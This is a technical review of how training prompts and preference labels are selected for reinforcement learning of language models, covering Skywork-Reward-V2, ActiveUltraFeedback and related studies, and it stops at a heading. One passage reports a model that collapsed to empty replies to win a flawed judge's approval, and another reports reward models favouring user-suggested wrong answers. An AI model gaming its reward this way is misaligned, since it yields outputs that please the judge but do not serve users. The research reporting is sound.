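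A developer can give hard prompts more attempts instead of dropping them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling confines training to a narrow band of medium difficulty because it gives every prompt the same number of attempts. Its own method gives harder prompts more attempts. *CoScale-RL* (2026) also recommends larger groups for hard problems. The extra attempts use more compute per prompt, but they keep problems in the training set that the model has only just begun to solve.

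### When the correct answer has to be bought

Difficulty filtering assumes that the developer already has the correct answers. Pikus and colleagues recommend spending an annotation budget on hard examples, but they measured difficulty by checking attempts against known solutions, which a developer who still has to buy the solutions can't do.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer each prompt several times and use its most common answer as a free label. They then obtain the correct answer for 20% of prompts. To choose these prompts, they calculate the advantages of all the answers twice, once with the free label and once with the correct one, and measure the distance between the two sets.

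Suppose five of eight attempts give answer A, two give B and one gives C. If A is correct, the distance is zero and buying the label changes nothing. If B is correct, the distance is 5.3, because training on the free label would have rewarded five wrong answers and penalised two right ones. If all three answers are wrong, the distance is 2.8, because a bought label can stop the model from learning a mistake but there is no correct attempt to reinforce.

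Nobody can calculate this distance before buying the label, so the researchers trained two small classifiers to help. The first predicts whether the most common answer is correct. The second estimates the distance for the prompts where it probably isn't. The method buys labels where the estimate is highest, trains on the free labels that look most reliable, and drops the remaining prompts. The table gives average scores on six maths tests:

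| Labels used | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labels only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% bought at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% bought where answers vary most | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% bought using the classifiers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All correct labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Buying labels at random was no better on average than buying none. The remaining free labels included many mistakes, which the model learned and repeated in later ones. Choosing prompts by how much the answers varied didn't help much either, because a model can give the same wrong answer almost every time.

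In this experiment, part of the classifiers' advantage came from dropping unreliable free labels. Even when Wang, Lu and colleagues used the true distances to choose which labels to buy, but kept all the other free labels, the models scored lower than with the classifiers. The other selection methods also did better when the models trained only on the bought labels.

### Simpler prompts for the preference stage

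Rufus-Air's last stage had no correct answers to check against. A reward model scored each answer instead, and Chang and colleagues chose prompts that it could score reliably. They used Skywork-Reward-V2, an open model whose developer had aimed new labels at an earlier reward model's errors. They considered prompts from three public sets of human preferences:

| Source | Original size | Usable pairs | Average length of preferred answer |
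|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 1,055 tokens |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 439 tokens |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | 79 tokens |

Chang and colleagues chose HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, which has by far the shortest answers. HelpSteer3 offered broader and more complex prompts, but the reward model had trouble scoring Rufus-Air's answers to them. The reward scores rose slowly during training, while Rufus-Air got worse at science and at following instructions. Prompts that tested complex instructions or tool use were unsuitable for the same reason. They report no specific problem with the Arena prompts.

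HelpSteer3 had looked promising beforehand because the reward model separated its existing preferred and rejected answers by a wider margin than in the other two sets. A developer who tests a reward model only on existing pairs may therefore overestimate how well it will score new answers.

Training on all of HH-RLHF's prompts damaged the model's coding and instruction following, so Chang and colleagues removed prompts whose recorded answers were missing, empty or otherwise unusable. They used the remaining prompts for training and ignored the human labels. At each step, the reward model scored five new answers to each of 768 prompts, and it had scored roughly 110,000 answers by the time training reached the version that Amazon released.

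A difficulty filter based on mixed groups would do little here, because a reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score. But some of the differences are noise, which GRPO can magnify. If one answer out of 16 beats the rest, its advantage is 3.75 whether it leads by a full point or a tenth of a point. Chang and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation in the web search stage, where the AI judge was noisy, and scores on held-out questions rose by about six points.

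The preference stage raised Rufus-Air's win rate on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on its creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. An AI judge compared Rufus-Air's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. The team had monitored reward scores on Arena-Hard prompts during training, which may have inflated the results slightly. The gains show that simple training prompts can improve answers to harder ones. In creative writing, Rufus-Air still trailed GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's chat version of the same base model, which scored 60.3%. Chang and colleagues haven't yet tried a reward model tuned for style.

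## Skywork-Reward-V2: labels aimed at a reward model's errors

The reward model that scored Rufus-Air's open-ended answers belongs to Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight small reward models that Skywork AI released in 2025. Skywork AI built them from 40 million preference pairs that others had published. Its staff checked a small share of the pairs by hand, found where a reward model disagreed with their judgments, and had AI judges relabel similar pairs.

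In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained on 26 million pairs from the full collection, which they call SynPref-40M. Their main 8B reward model averaged 85.8% on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A Llama 8B model trained by reinforcement learning with the new reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat tests, compared with 34.4 when trained with an older Skywork reward model more than three times as large.

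### Forty million second-hand labels

The pairs came from more than 40 public datasets and were already labelled. Language models had written prompts or answers for over 99% of them and had supplied many of the labels. Some of those labels are doubtful. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to look for mislabelled pairs in open preference datasets and flagged fewer in a set of code pairs, where faults such as syntax errors are easier to see.

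Pooling the datasets doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each popular dataset and another on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9%, slightly below the 69.4% for the model trained on the best single dataset, Ai2's preference data for OLMo 2 1B.

Even the 80,000 pairs that Skywork AI chose as its starting point had a strong bias toward elaborate answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports on a 9B reward model trained on those pairs alone. On RM-Bench, the model picked the right answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was the more elaborate one, but only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

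### Stage one: from a known error to similar pairs

Before anyone relabels a pair, language models describe it. They note the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is and what the user probably wants, and they write a short guideline for judging that particular pair. Stage one then runs as follows:

1. People verify a set of pairs, called the gold set. They may search the web, have a model run code or consult other AI models, but they must make the final decision themselves.
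2. The team trains a reward model on pairs that AI judges have labelled and tests it on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair, a program retrieves similar pairs from the unverified pool, and more of them if the reward model got the gold pair wrong.
4. Several AI judges label the retrieved pairs. Each judge sees up to eight similar pairs with their human labels, answers several times, and contributes to a combined verdict.
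5. The new labels join the training data, people add to the gold set, and the next round begins.

Liu and colleagues ran eight rounds, which produced just under a million pairs. The number of pairs to retrieve depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred:

- 8, if p is 0.5 or less
- 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p is above 0.5

The formula gives 3.6 at p = 0.55, so the program retrieves four pairs, and 1.6 at p = 0.8, so it retrieves two. The program still retrieves one pair for a gold pair that the model gets right with 99% confidence.

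Suppose the gold set has 1,000 pairs. The reward model gets 200 wrong, 100 narrowly right at p = 0.55, and the other 700 right at p = 0.9. The program retrieves 1,600 pairs for the mistakes, 400 for the narrow successes and 700 for the rest. Mistakes make up 20% of the gold set but account for 59% of the retrieved pairs, before any duplicates are removed.

The Skywork rule differs from active selection based on uncertainty, which favours near-ties. If the reward model gives the right answer a 2% chance, it is confidently wrong, and uncertainty-based selection would pass over the pair. The Skywork rule retrieves eight neighbours for it, the maximum. But a person has to label the gold pair first, because the mistake can't be identified without a human label.

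The search matches pairs by their prompts and descriptions, not by answers, so the reward model may already be right about many of the pairs the search finds. The search also can't target a fault that never shows up in the gold set, and it can only retrieve pairs that are in the public datasets. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of the collection, role play makes up 0.37%, and over 95% of the pairs are in English.

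Liu and colleagues had people start with objective, uncontroversial pairs and drop any they couldn't decide, whereas some systems send people only the items that an AI judge is likely to get wrong. Many pairs in the pool were too ambiguous to decide, such as two answers that asked the same clarifying question in different words. Stage one therefore concentrates on pairs that are hard for the reward model but reasonably clear to a careful person, and it helps little with questions on which people disagree.

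Fewer than 20 annotators did this work over about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per label, well below Lambert's figure of $1 or more, though some of the annotators were members of the research team who worked unpaid.

### Stage two: new labels only for disagreements

Stage one left tens of millions of pairs untouched, and relabelling them all would have cost too much. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the best reward model from stage one over them. If the model gave the existing winner more than a 50% chance of being the better response, they kept the pair with its old label. Otherwise, they sent the pair to the AI judges, which were again given similar human-labelled examples.

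In stage two, a pair is not reviewed even if p is only just above 0.5. A pair at p = 0.55 gets no new labels, whereas a gold pair with the same p in stage one leads to four. More than 96% of the final training pairs came through stage two, so most of the data depends on how well its filter works.

The old label and the reward model can be wrong in the same way, and no judge ever sees such a pair. Suppose 20% of the old labels are wrong, and the reward model agrees with 80% of the correct ones. About 6% of the pairs that skip review are mislabelled if it also agrees with 20% of the wrong labels, and about 14% if it agrees with half of them. Shared mistakes are quite likely because the reward model learned from pairs from the same kinds of public data.

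Liu and colleagues added a safeguard. They trained a second reward model, the gold model, only on pairs that people had verified. An old label had to agree with the gold model and with either the stage-one model or the AI judges. About five million pairs passed this check without any new label. The team also tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs, and had people judge random samples of both groups:

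| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork 8B model | 69% | 57% |
| Stage-one model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Stage-one and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The gold model was a better filter than the stage-one model, although it probably learned from far fewer pairs. Adding the stage-one model to it improved agreement by only two to four points. People still disagreed with one in seven of the kept labels. If that rate held across all 26 million pairs, they would disagree with about 3.6 million. Some of those disagreements will be matters of taste.

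The pipeline overcame much of the style bias in its starting data. On the RM-Bench items where the wrong answer is more elaborate, the 8B model built on Llama 3.1 scored 86.5%. An 8B model built on Qwen3 scored only 70.1% after training on the same pairs, so the base model also matters.

Other biases remained. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models and two other reward models. They added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to questions that each model could otherwise judge correctly. The three Skywork models then preferred the wrong answer 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. An Ai2 reward model with the same Llama base as the 31% model preferred it 58% of the time, so Skywork's data may have reduced this bias without removing it.

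The Llama-based Skywork model had also overcorrected for length, so it scored some long correct answers below shorter wrong ones. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it included an admission of doubt. Fein and colleagues didn't trace these faults to particular training pairs, so the faults could have come from stage two, the base models, the AI judges or the human labels.

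### More pairs without better checking

Liu and colleagues used an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, to separate the effect of data quantity from that of quality. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs in stage two did not improve on the initial reward model, but scores kept rising as they added checked pairs. An 8B model trained on only about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the total, beat the best earlier 70B model.

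They also compared four ways of treating the pairs collected in stage one. The table gives average test scores:

| Treatment of the pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels, unchecked | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Checked by AI judges and a reward model, with no human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Checked with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
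| Checked with human guidance, with rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

One round with human guidance did about as well as eight rounds without it. If developers can reliably identify a wrong label, they can reverse it and get as much information as from a right one. By round eight, reversing the labels of rejected pairs added four points when people had guided the checking, but only 0.3 points when AI judges and a reward model had worked alone.

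Millions of unchecked labels can still help when they come from a better source. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the winner. As the number of pairs grew, models of every size became better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws. A 72B model also improved steadily on questions with a correct answer, while a 7B model got worse on some of the harder ones. More data didn't help models of any size on tests of subjective preference.

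Voters tend to prefer longer answers, and the extra data helped most with pairs where they chose the shorter one. Early in training, the model picked the winner in 82% of pairs where the winner was longer, but in only 57% of those where it was shorter. As it trained on more pairs, its accuracy hardly changed on the first group but kept rising on the second. A large sample of ordinary data can therefore help with less common cases, provided it contains enough of them and their labels are sound.

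Several differences could explain why more data helped Wang, Lin and colleagues more than it helped Skywork AI. StackExchange votes come from many people, whereas AI models produced much of Skywork's pool. The source matters, because equal numbers of pairs from Reddit and Quora gave worse results than StackExchange on all five tests. The largest Skywork-Reward-V2 model also has only 8B parameters, and Skywork AI's average score mixes subjective tests with objective ones. Nobody has compared the two kinds of data in one experiment at the same scale.

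### Effort per label

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their pipeline separately in the first round only, because each later round builds on the one before and labelling takes a long time. In that round, having AI judges check the pairs without human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled pairs raised it by 0.9 points over plain AI labelling.

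A further test suggests that the benefit of human labels depends on how annotators work. The starting model scored 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also saw the description and guideline for each pair, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which included using search engines and AI assistants.

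Each group of labels covered different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided labelling is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gain from the full procedure is much larger than that difference. Unaided people added little more than an unaided AI judge did. Most of the benefit came from giving people clear criteria and a way to check facts.

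*CDRRM* (2026) found something similar for AI judges. When a judge received explicit criteria for each comparison, its accuracy rose with training data up to about 3,000 examples, then stayed level up to 20,000. Clear criteria seem to leave the judge less to learn from additional examples.

Liu and colleagues don't report how long each kind of human label took, so it is unclear whether the gain justified the extra cost per label. An annotation could take anywhere from ten seconds to five minutes. The full procedure produced eight times the gain of unaided labelling, but it may also have cost several times as much. In the eight-round comparison, though, buying more unchecked labels was a poor substitute for checking.

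Liu and colleagues suggest a $50,000 budget that assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label with human examples, and $0.01 for a stage-two check. They put half the money toward 50,000 human labels and the other half toward 500,000 AI labels and several million checks, but the AI labels alone would cost $25,000. The budget would cover 50,000 human labels, 200,000 AI labels and 1.5 million checks. People would then label 3% of the pairs, using half the budget.

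At the scale of SynPref-40M, checking 39 million pairs at one cent each would cost $390,000, nearly eight times the price of 100,000 human labels. Even one-cent checks can take most of a budget when a developer runs them on every pair, so it is worth asking how much the last ten million pairs add.

None of these experiments measures how much it helps to aim labels at the reward model's errors. In the one-round test, the AI judges labelled a random sample of pairs, so the 0.9-point gain came from the human examples in their instructions. The eight-round comparison used the same retrieved pairs with and without human guidance. Liu and colleagues report no run that replaced the retrieved pairs with an equal number of randomly chosen ones in every round, so error-driven retrieval may have contributed a great deal to the final result or almost nothing.

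## Two experiments that compare active selection with random sampling

Two experiments from 2026 compared labels chosen by active selection with an equal number of random ones, which Skywork AI had not done, and got different results. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that some selection rules did better with 10,000 labels than random selection did with 60,000. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that a method that took 20 times as long as random selection had no consistent advantage over it.

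### Early results with robots and video games

Active selection has been used since the start of modern training on human preferences. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels collected so far. They drew ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair they showed to a person, and kept the ones on which the three models' predictions varied most. If models trained on much the same labels disagree about a pair, those labels probably aren't enough to predict which clip people would prefer.

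The researchers then replaced this rule with random selection. They ran each robot task five times with 700 labels and each game three times with 5,500 labels. A program that knew the true score supplied all the labels. They reported that choosing by disagreement "actually impairs performance" on some tasks, and called their rule a crude approximation. They wrote that the choice would ideally depend on the expected value of each answer.

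The timing of the labels had a clearer effect. When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them as a result.

They also reported that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were so close, they saw diminishing returns from reducing the number of labels further.

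Later experiments with simulated robots mildly favour active selection. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) found that choosing by model disagreement beat random selection with a budget of 100 labels. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found the same on one task, but the advantage depended on how many random labels came first. It was largest with 50, probably because 25 were too few for the models' disagreement to be informative, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without any selection. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain clips helped modestly, but the amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered much more than which clips it used.

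### ActiveUltraFeedback: two answers out of thirty

UltraFeedback is a public collection of about 60,000 prompts with AI-labelled answers. Melikidze and colleagues, who work mainly at ETH Zurich, kept the prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from thirty open models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They worked through the prompts in batches of 64, and every model answered every prompt. Twenty small networks then scored each answer. The researchers used the average score as an estimate of the answer's quality and the spread of the scores as the uncertainty in that estimate.

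A selection rule picked two of the 30 answers. An AI judge, Qwen3-235B, rated both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average rating became the preferred one. Before the next batch began, the small networks trained on the labels collected so far.

The researchers tested five rules that use these estimates:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, however good or bad the answers are.
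- Double Thompson sampling draws a random score for each answer from its plausible range and takes the highest, then draws again to find an opponent.
- MaxMinLCB takes the answer with the best worst-case chance against any rival, and pairs it with the rival it is least sure to beat.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest answer from one random draw and the lowest from another.
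- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one answer's range to the bottom of the other's.

Suppose a prompt has four answers with these estimated scores: A at 2.0 ± 0.2, B at 1.8 ± 0.2, C at −1.0 ± 0.3 and D at 0 ± 1.2. InfoMax would compare C with D, the two weak answers. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB would compare A with B, the two strong ones. DeltaUCB would compare A with C, and DRTS would usually compare A or B with C.

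Four simpler rules served as baselines. The random rule picks two answers at random. UltraFeedback's original rule has the judge rate four random answers and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst. The size rule from delta learning always marks Qwen3-32B's answer as better than Qwen3-0.6B's, without using a judge.

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule's pairs to train an 8B Tülu 3 model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The DPO column gives the average gain on four tests, which cover school maths, exact instructions, truthfulness and chat. All gains are in percentage points:

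| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Average quality gap (judge's scale) | Gain from DPO | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Size rule | 0 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
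| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The three standard rules gained at most half as much from DPO as random selection did, while DRTS and DeltaUCB gained more than two and a half times as much as random selection. Gains were generally larger when the quality gap was wider. Every rule with an average gap of one point or less gained under five points, and all those with a wider gap gained more than 11.

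Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found the best answers without wasting many comparisons on poor ones, as they were designed to. But both answers in their pairs averaged above 4.5 out of 5, so DPO had little contrast to learn from. InfoMax failed because it often compared two mediocre answers. It selects for uncertainty, which was greatest for answers from small, older models because those models are erratic.

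With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough to beat 60,000 pairs from random selection, UltraFeedback's rule or the three standard rules.

Each of these rules chooses exactly one pair of answers per prompt, so a rare kind of prompt gets no more labels than it would under random selection. The experiment therefore can't show whether a developer should aim labels at hard or rare prompts. Melikidze and colleagues leave the selection of prompts to future work.

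### How far the gains hold

The best figures somewhat overstate the rules' performance. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS averaged 11.4 points and DeltaUCB 10.1. They also chose each rule's settings using the final test scores, which tends to favour lucky results, whereas random selection has no settings to tune. But the three standard rules were tuned the same way and still did badly.

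More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that an AI judge scores. On the other three tests, the lead averaged 4.7 points. The ranking was much the same on three other collections of prompts, but it depended partly on the training method. With IPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs raised the average score by 12.3 points, although that gain required a large dataset.

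For reward models, random selection did about as well as DRTS and DeltaUCB. It gained 27.8 points in a single run, while DRTS gained 27.7 and DeltaUCB 28.2 over the five seeds. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a reward model benefits more from variety than from wide gaps. The size rule's poor result fits this, since the rule always compares the same two models.

InfoMax and MaxMinLCB were the worst rules for DPO, but InfoMax trained better reward models than random selection on three of the four collections. This is closer to what the theory predicts, because the argument for labelling uncertain pairs is about learning scores. Zhao and Jun, who favour near-ties, also tested their methods on reward models. They report better accuracy and better results from best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one.

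The selection rules also benefited from a reward model's earlier training. The 20 small networks received each answer as processed by a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs, so they probably needed very few new labels to distinguish good answers from bad ones. A developer in a field without a good reward model might save much less.

### Random Is Hard to Beat: answers from one model

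Oh and colleagues studied online DPO. At each step, the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, a judge labels some pairs of those answers, and the model trains on the labeled pairs before writing more.

The active method first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, where the model gives a low average probability to the answers it has just written. From these prompts, it then picks the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO score, which measures how far an answer's probability has moved since training began. The comparison method picks pairs at random and uses the same number of labels.

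They trained four models of 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from a weak older reward model to GPT-5. For each combination, they measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, and how much the model's accuracy changed on seven standard tests.

Their results cover 27 combinations of model, judge and task, with three runs for most of them. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family, and active selection had the higher rate in the other ten. Many of the differences are small. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection, so the actively chosen labels did not improve the model.

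Active selection also took 20.2 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing, labelling and training took 181 seconds rather than nine, because active selection required generating and scoring many more candidates.

The one clear benefit of active selection was fewer collapses, in which a model learned to satisfy a flawed judge and lost its other abilities. In one run, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to none, and by the end the judge preferred its empty replies to the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B's accuracy fell under random selection by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, but barely changed under active selection.

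That benefit is uncertain because there were only three runs. The variation in the first of those averages is consistent with one run collapsing and two being nearly unharmed. Some runs with active selection also collapsed. On general instructions, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average with active selection and the weakest judge, but gained 1.1 with random selection.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, on models of at most seven billion parameters and prompts from two public datasets. Another active method, such as one that aimed for variety, might do better.

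### Why the two experiments disagree

Both studies include methods that select for wide gaps, so the choice between near-ties and wide gaps can't be the whole explanation. The source of the answers probably matters more. Melikidze and colleagues took answers from 30 models of very different quality, so their rules could select pairs with wide gaps. Oh and colleagues took every answer from the model being trained, so even the widest gap may have been small.

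A test in ActiveUltraFeedback supports this explanation. DRTS did substantially worse when only the 15 largest models wrote answers. With the five largest and the five smallest, it did about as well as with all 30.

The two studies also measured gaps differently. Melikidze and colleagues used a reward model's estimate of quality. The other study used the DPO score, which starts at zero for every answer, so at first it doesn't distinguish wide gaps from narrow ones. Later in training, a large gap means that the model already strongly favors one answer. If the judge prefers the same answer, the model learns little from the label.

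Oh and colleagues selected prompts as well as pairs, whereas Melikidze and colleagues labelled a pair for every prompt. Oh and colleagues ran the two stages of the active method together, so their results don't show whether the choice of prompts or the choice of pairs limited its performance.

Active selection can still help when all the answers come from one model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) took all their answers from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a reward model's uncertainty to choose which ones to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched a conventional method that used 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold advantage at a million labels.

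The tenfold saving comes from several changes. The conventional method collected all its labels on the starting model's answers, while the new method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. It also changed the training rule to stop the language model from getting worse over time. Random selection could benefit from both changes.

The labels also suited the method unusually well. A larger reward model supplied them in place of people, choosing at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and also scored the results. A real judge may have biases that are absent from the final test.

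Asghari and colleagues trained a separate reward model, and they report that versions without one weren't competitive. The reward model may partly explain why uncertainty was useful to them, since it can apply what it learns from one informative label to many new answers.

### Choosing prompts instead of pairs

Other researchers have tried to choose the prompts that are worth labelling. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, had a model write five answers to each prompt. A reward model then estimated p, the chance that one answer would beat another, for every pair of answers. Preference variance is the average over all the pairs of

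(p − ½)²

If one answer in every pair has a 60% chance of being preferred, the preference variance is 0.01. If the chance is 90%, the variance is 0.16. A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because all the answers are similar. A request for help with hacking can score high because some answers comply and others refuse.

Guo and colleagues proved that the size of the DPO update from a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. If the constant is the same for both, the limit for a prompt with a variance of 0.16 is about 2.5 times the limit for one with a variance of 0.01. This is a reason to skip prompts with low variance, but it doesn't guarantee that prompts with high variance will produce large updates.

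The measured gains were small. Guo and colleagues trained two models on two collections of prompts, using either the half with the highest variance or a random half. Models trained on the high-variance half scored 0.2 to 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length. Choosing prompts by variance also gave an uncorrected win rate one to two points higher than choosing them by their single widest reward gap.

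They also trained a model on only the tenth of UltraFeedback with the highest variance. It scored 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2, and a model trained on the whole dataset scored 36.4%. They present this as a saving in human annotation, but UltraFeedback's labels came from an AI judge. Because the comparison was with the full dataset, it doesn't show how much better the chosen tenth was than a random tenth.

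Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, select the prompts for which they are least sure how good the best answer is. With small budgets of human labels, they report gains of more than 13% over other methods. Their mathematical guarantee covers the prompt on which the model does worst. This makes it more relevant to rare cases than most methods, which aim at an average that rare cases hardly affect. But the proof covers a simplified setting, and they had to change the method considerably to use it with language models.

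Some evidence suggests that the hardest examples do harm. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a preference dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured each model's loss on the other half. They did this three times and ranked every pair by its average loss. A high loss means a model trained on similar data still favours the wrong answer, or barely favours the right one.

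Leaving out the hardest pairs raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9% to 16%. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs, and the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a three-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that some pairs are beyond a small model's abilities.

They tested whether mislabelling was to blame by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, and this didn't help. The test rules out labels that are mostly wrong, but the labels could still be close to random. If half the labels on a set of near-ties are wrong, reversing them all leaves half wrong. The hardest pairs may therefore include many that no judge could label reliably.

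The method can rank the pairs only after they are labelled, so it improves training but doesn't reduce the amount of labelling needed. It also suggests that a developer who uses DPO with a small model should be wary of labelling the hardest pairs.

### When selecting costs more than labelling

Selection saves money only if it costs less than the labels it makes unnecessary. Let a be the full cost of a randomly chosen pair, including writing the two answers and labelling them, and let s be the extra cost of selecting a pair. If selection reaches the same result with k times fewer pairs, it is cheaper when

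k > 1 + s / a

Melikidze and colleagues report the computing time for about 60,000 prompts. Writing all 30 answers took 600 GPU-hours, judging all of them took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. Random selection needs only two answers per prompt, so its writing and judging take a fifteenth of those amounts:

| GPU-hours for 60,000 pairs | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
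| Writing answers | 40 | 600 |
| Choosing pairs | 0 | 32 |
| Judging two answers per prompt | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 672 |

Here s / a is 592 / 80, or 7.4, so active selection costs less than random labelling only if it cuts the number of pairs more than 8.4-fold, from 60,000 to below about 7,100. The best selection rules beat 60,000 random pairs with 5,000 to 10,000 selected ones. Selection costs 30% less than random labelling if it needs 5,000 pairs and 40% more if it needs 10,000.

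The price of the label changes the answer completely. If a GPU-hour costs $3, writing two answers costs about $0.002 per pair and selecting a pair costs an extra $0.03:

| Labeller | Price per label | Selection pays if it cuts the number of pairs by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| A person | $1 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-235B, the judge in ActiveUltraFeedback | $0.002 | 8.4 |
| Jev, the cheapest judge in the first section | $0.00007 | 15 |

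To pay for itself, selection has to make 3% of labels unnecessary when humans provide them, and about 93% when the cheapest judge does. Even cheaper labels would hardly change the calculation, because nearly all the money then goes on writing answers.

If the 30 answers already exist, selection takes much less compute. It then adds 32 GPU-hours to the 40 for judging, so it saves compute overall if it cuts the number of pairs by a factor of more than 1.8. Filtering prompts can also take a lot of compute. To keep the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance, a developer has to generate and score 50 answers for every prompt labelled, although one fairly small model can generate them all.

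If the selected labels are no better than random ones, k is 1 and selection loses money at any label price. This was roughly true in most of Oh and colleagues' tests, so more expensive labels wouldn't have justified their method.

A developer may also care more about getting a better model than about lowering the cost. In ActiveUltraFeedback, DPO on 60,000 random pairs never matched DPO on the best selected pairs, so a larger random sample at a lower price might not have closed the gap. But the size rule did at least as well as the best selected pairs on the same DPO tests, and it used only two answers per prompt, with no selection and no judge. For DPO on ordinary prompts, choosing which models write the answers can therefore be a cheaper way to get useful contrasts than choosing among 30 answers afterwards.

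## HyPER and Google Ads: sending people only the cases AI labels badly

When people supply the labels, careful selection saves money overall even if it avoids only a few labels in every hundred. Developers can have an AI judge label most cases cheaply and send people only the cases it labels badly, but they have to find those cases without first paying people to label everything. HyPER, a method from Ai2, predicts from the features of a pair whether a human label will help. RLTHF, from Microsoft, looks for AI labels that don't fit a reward model trained on them. Google's ads team looks for similar ads to which a model has given opposite labels.

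### HyPER: predicting the best mixture of labels

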